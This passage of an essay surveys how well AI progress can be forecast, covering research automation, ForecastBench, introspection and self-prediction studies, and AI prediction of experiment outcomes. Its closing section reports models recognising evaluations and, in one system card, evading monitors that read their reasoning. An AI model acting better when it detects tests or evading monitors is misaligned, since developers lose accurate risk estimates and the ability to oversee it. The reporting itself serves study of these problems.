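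These studies are small, and they set a high standard. The reviewers in the second study knew that an AI had written the papers. Owen's study used a human method that had worked, but most human attempts to invent a training method with the same resources would also have failed. AI did better on an easier test. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop. But the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions, and only one of the three papers the system's developers entered passed.

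The newest results show the same division between engineering and judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong tried six models on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

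AI can have original ideas, as the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis show. In mathematics, though, a proof checker immediately rejects every bad idea. An AI researcher may need weeks and many chips to find out that an idea is bad, so the choice of which ideas to try first matters much more.

### How strong is the feedback now?

AI doesn't have to do whole projects to speed up research. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight. But the participants had a clear numerical goal, and AI helps most with tasks of that kind.

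METR has also assessed progress inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its index of benchmark scores, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of this, but had no decisive evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed from the published version most of what METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check its judgment. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) shows that the published points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, followed by a smaller acceleration of about 1.6 times.

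Other measures give conflicting results. Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that each of them gets more than twice as much research done, if the code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues don't accept the calculation. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much. In August, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, METR (2026) looked for faster discovery outside the laboratories. It found weak signs in mathematics and no clear sign in the search for more efficient algorithms.

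If AI progress speeds up, the main alternative to crediting AI's own research is increased spending on computing power. Anthropic's spending on it has been growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More chips allow larger models and more experiments, so progress could accelerate even if AI contributed nothing to the research.

In a rough calculation with METR's horizons, the forecast depends heavily on how much of the recent speedup AI itself caused. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes in 2023. A working week is 600 times as long. Over the same period the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, so the growth rate nearly doubled. If AI's own contribution to research caused all of that change, *b* is about 0.1 and the formula goes to infinity in about four years. If extra spending caused half of the change,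 *b* is about 0.05 and the formula goes to infinity in about eight years. If extra spending caused all of it, *b* is zero and the formula never goes to infinity.

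## AI systems as forecasters of themselves and of other AI

People made nearly all the forecasts of AI progress in the last section, and many of those forecasts were wrong. If only a very capable mind could understand a superintelligence, one remedy is to let AI do the forecasting. A forecaster weaker than the superintelligence would still face a capability gap, and an equally capable one would be another system we couldn't understand. But the gap might be narrower for an AI than for us, and an AI might also know things about itself that no outsider could find out.

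### Forecasting the world

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome that served as the start-up analyst's penalty. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, the score is

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains;
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

Lower Brier scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Claude's forecast of 0.05 per cent for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would score 0.999 if a proof were found, close to the worst possible score of 1.

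The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. Epoch AI points out that models can't have learned the answers in training, because the events haven't happened yet.

An earlier update from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. A forecaster who gave about 72 per cent to the actual outcome of every question would get the first score, and one who gave about 68 per cent would get the second. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in fifteen months. The institute therefore projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026,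 with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

AI systems probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters in July 2026, slightly earlier than the central estimate of when they would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from three companies whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41 per cent of the time.

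The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed baseline. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, but the institute concedes that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that the database questions favour AI because they have long historical records and quick feedback. On market questions, superforecasters still led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 in April (higher is better), but Cassi's system had passed them there too by July.

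Even that result may mean less than it seems to, because forecasters see the current market price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares them with someone who simply copied that price. Of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, none had clearly beaten the price after allowing for the number of attempts, and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, but on these questions both may add little to an estimate other people had already made. Someone forecasting the first superintelligence would have no such price to start from, or only an unreliable one like those of the two small Millennium Prize markets.

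### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

Wolpert's theorem rules out complete self-prediction, but a model might still predict itself better than anyone else can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models what they would do in hypothetical cases. For example, they might ask a model for the second letter of the continuation it would write if given the words "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

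Before being trained on their own behaviour, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on thousands of examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same examples. The two models performed differently on new kinds of prompt, though they should have done about equally well if self-knowledge came only from the examples. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

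| Model whose behaviour was in question | Predicting itself | Predictions by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model could, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable. Extra training examples didn't close the gap. In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand answers from a Claude model. Without any new training in self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

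Binder and colleagues suspect that the model silently begins to produce the answer and then reads off the letter. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write or the length of a response. Models also had no special insight into whether a user could talk them out of an answer by asking "Are you sure?", which would matter much more to a safety tester than the answer's second letter. Llama predicted its own wavering 74.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5 per cent of the time.

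Later studies have mostly been less favourable. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises the possibility that a model's apparent advantage in predicting itself comes from its differences from the other model rather than from introspection. Models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and each model is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers asked models whether sentences were grammatical, the answers tracked the model's own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. It calls the overall evidence mixed. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a similar test using "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models guessed their own temperature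 no better than that of other models.

Another approach is to tamper with a model's internal activity and see whether it notices. In one experiment, Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a pattern representing some concept. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried this with four other models in *Can LLMs Introspect?* and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in this condition too. They may have noticed something odd without knowing whether it was inside them or in the text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but does not take self-prediction results like Binder's as showing any awareness of their own processing.

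Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to practical use in *Would this change your answer?* They looked for strange behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts when two quantities were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the predictions improved considerably, including on prompts from a new source. But when they trained two models on both models' data, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

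This partly helps people who want to forecast AI. If a system has no private knowledge of why it behaves as it does, an outsider with the same data can do just as well, and forecasters don't have to rely on what the system says about itself. Binder's result still holds for questions that a model can settle by starting to compute its answer, but anyone with access can settle those by running the model.

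### Foreseeing success and failure

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes a test in which models estimated their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before trying them. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

Agents remain overconfident even after they finish a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent reviewed its completed tasks and estimated that it had succeeded at 77 per cent of them, but the true figure was 22 per cent. Estimates were generally best when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs in its work.

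*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separately measures how well an agent can tell which tasks are hard and which of its attempts at the same task will fail, two abilities that an overall score combines. Two small agents did simulated household chores and rated their confidence at each step. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their confidence in the first few steps scored about 0.83 at telling easy chores from hard ones. It scored only 0.61 for one agent and 0.46 for the other at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same chore. The agents had some idea of which chores were hard, which an outsider could also judge, but little idea of whether they were about to fail at one. These were weak, untrained agents, and stronger ones may do better.

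### A threshold for self-improvement

Self-knowledge might also affect how far AI can improve itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture that a system can sustain its own improvement without human help only if it can simulate its own workings. They begin with the mathematician John von Neumann's view, from the late 1940s, that machines below some critical size could build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build machines as complex as themselves or more so. His self-copying machine has a constructor, a copier, a controller and a description of all three. The copier duplicates the description, the constructor builds a new machine by following one copy, and the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine.

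Zhang and colleagues replace the constructor with a simulator. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program that simulates its own code for some fixed number of steps, *T*. If one part of the program scores the simulated run and another rewrites the code, the program outputs a modified version of itself, which can do the same. Zhang and colleagues prove that a finite, self-contained system needs this kind of structure to have complete control over its own modification.

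The program can use the simulation to try out changes on short test cases, but not to predict its own future. Like Popper's calculating machine, it has no shortcut to its later results.

According to the paper, current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning scattered and unreliable self-knowledge. One reason is that a model has far too many weights, or parameters, to read at once. Nobody has shown that deployed models can inspect or alter their weights.

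This probably wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's machines could also improve without simulation, through random changes to their descriptions followed by selection, as organisms do. An AI company isn't a self-contained system either. Its agents can suggest a change to the next model, train it and measure what happens, whether or not any of them understands its own weights. The conjecture is also hard to use in a forecast, because Zhang and colleagues offer no scale for measuring how close a system is to the threshold.

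### Predicting which research ideas will work

An AI that could tell good research ideas from bad ones without running the experiments would remove much of the waiting that slows AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters a research goal and two methods, and asked which method had done better on most of the relevant tests. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier comparisons and let it consult older papers. On 45 pairs about language models, it chose correctly 64.4 per cent of the time. Panels of five experts, deciding by majority vote, were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance.

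The system got 29 right and the panels got 22. The best experts on each topic, whom the researchers picked after seeing the scores, got 27, and the system's lead of two answers over them means little. The system's 77 per cent on the full set of 1,585 pairs is stronger evidence, though there was no human score for comparison. The leading models of the time scored close to chance without special training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that training raised a much smaller model's score from 20 to 77 per cent. Guessing between two options would score about 50 per cent, so some of that gain may have come from learning to give a usable answer.

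Newer models do better without such training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs and predict the effect of each. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82 per cent of cases, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the results. The researchers estimate that running only the change it ranked highest in a large batch would yield, on average, about 70 per cent of the gain from the best change. All five models tested underestimated large effects. The study did not include human forecasters.

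Researchers routinely watch the early part of a training run and stop it if it looks hopeless. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict the rest of a run from its first 20 per cent, using 682 real runs. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on smooth curves, against 0.62 for a good curve-fitting program that used no information about the experiment. On noisy curves from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably identified the runs that would fail, which are the ones a researcher would most like to stop.

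In other sciences, models and experts are both poor at predicting experimental results. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun testing models on 21 unpublished biology results.

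Models seem to have no special insight into their own research proposals. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), AI agents proposed 415 small experiments and forecast which would pass a threshold the agents had set. Their forecasts were better than ones based only on the overall success rate, but not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read the proposals. Models' ability to choose experiments is improving quickly, though. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared models with 24 human experts by how much computing each needed to reach a given result, and found that the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

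All these forecasters were given the idea they had to judge. Popper's argument concerns ideas that nobody has had yet, and there is much less evidence about forecasting those. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) describes a test in which models predicted the topics of later papers. One model's forecasts matched more papers than the others' did, apparently in part because they were broader. A forecast that somebody will "improve reasoning with feedback" will probably come true, but it is too vague for researchers to use. The study does not establish whether any model anticipated a specific new contribution.

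### How a weaker judge can check a stronger forecaster

Someone who couldn't have made a forecast themselves needs some way to decide whether to believe it. For questions that resolve within weeks, the forecaster's track record is enough, which is why we can trust weather services without understanding how they work. A track record helps much less when the forecast is about a single event of a new kind.

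Suppose one AI gives a 90 per cent chance that the first superintelligence will let people switch it off, and another gives 60 per cent. If the superintelligence does allow it, that result favours the first forecast by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1. If there were a hundred independent cases and the system allowed it in ninety of them, the evidence would favour the first forecast by several billion to one. But there will be only one first superintelligence, and we would want to know which forecast to trust before switching it on.

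Forecasting skill doesn't carry over dependably even between similar tasks, so we can't rely on a record from other questions. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81 per cent of the variation on one machine-learning problem and 2 per cent on another. Karvonen and colleagues found a similar problem with tools that interpret a model's internal activity. Such tools had helped to uncover odd behaviours that earlier researchers had planted in models. But when the behaviours arose naturally, none of the three tools tested helped an AI predict them better than it could from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues note that people most need these tools when there is no other way to check the answer.

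A forecaster could make up for low accuracy by knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The human experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study were right about 5 per cent of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment, and about 80 per cent of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, however predictable they considered the outcome. An expert with the same overall accuracy is far more useful, because a laboratory can act on the expert's confident predictions and run experiments for the rest.

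A judge can also check whether forecasts agree with one another. If an AI gives a 30 per cent chance that a model will deceive its users this year and a 40 per cent chance that it will do so *and* that someone will notice, at least one of those figures is wrong. But consistent forecasts can still be mistaken, since they may all follow from the same false assumption.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour in words. The explanations helped weaker AI judges predict what the model would do, but misled stronger judges with confident, specific claims that were often false.

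### Models that recognise tests

Many forecasts about an AI system depend on testing it. Developers watch what it does in a few thousand artificial situations and expect similar behavior in real use. These forecasts are less reliable if the system can distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the situation it was given.

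If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, forecasts based on its test results can be badly wrong. Suppose it misbehaves in 5 per cent of the cases it doesn't recognise as tests, and never in those it does. If it recognises four tests in five, it will misbehave in 1 per cent of tests, and the developers will underestimate the problem fivefold. If it recognises 99 in a hundred, a thousand tests will probably turn up one failure or none. This error can occur even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

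In September 2026 OpenAI added a caution of this kind to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the evidence that the model recognises evaluations. Two months later Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted findings from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

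Developers can make tests more like real use. OpenAI tries to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with its own staff's traffic on Codex, its coding agent. This should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, but a more capable model may still be able to tell. Developers can also count how often a model mentions being tested, although this misses cases where the model recognises a test without saying so.

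METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much uncertainty remains even about existing systems. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR wasn't confident that the assessment's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Limited capability is a good reason for confidence about a model that people can already examine, but it can't support a forecast that a superintelligence would be low-risk.
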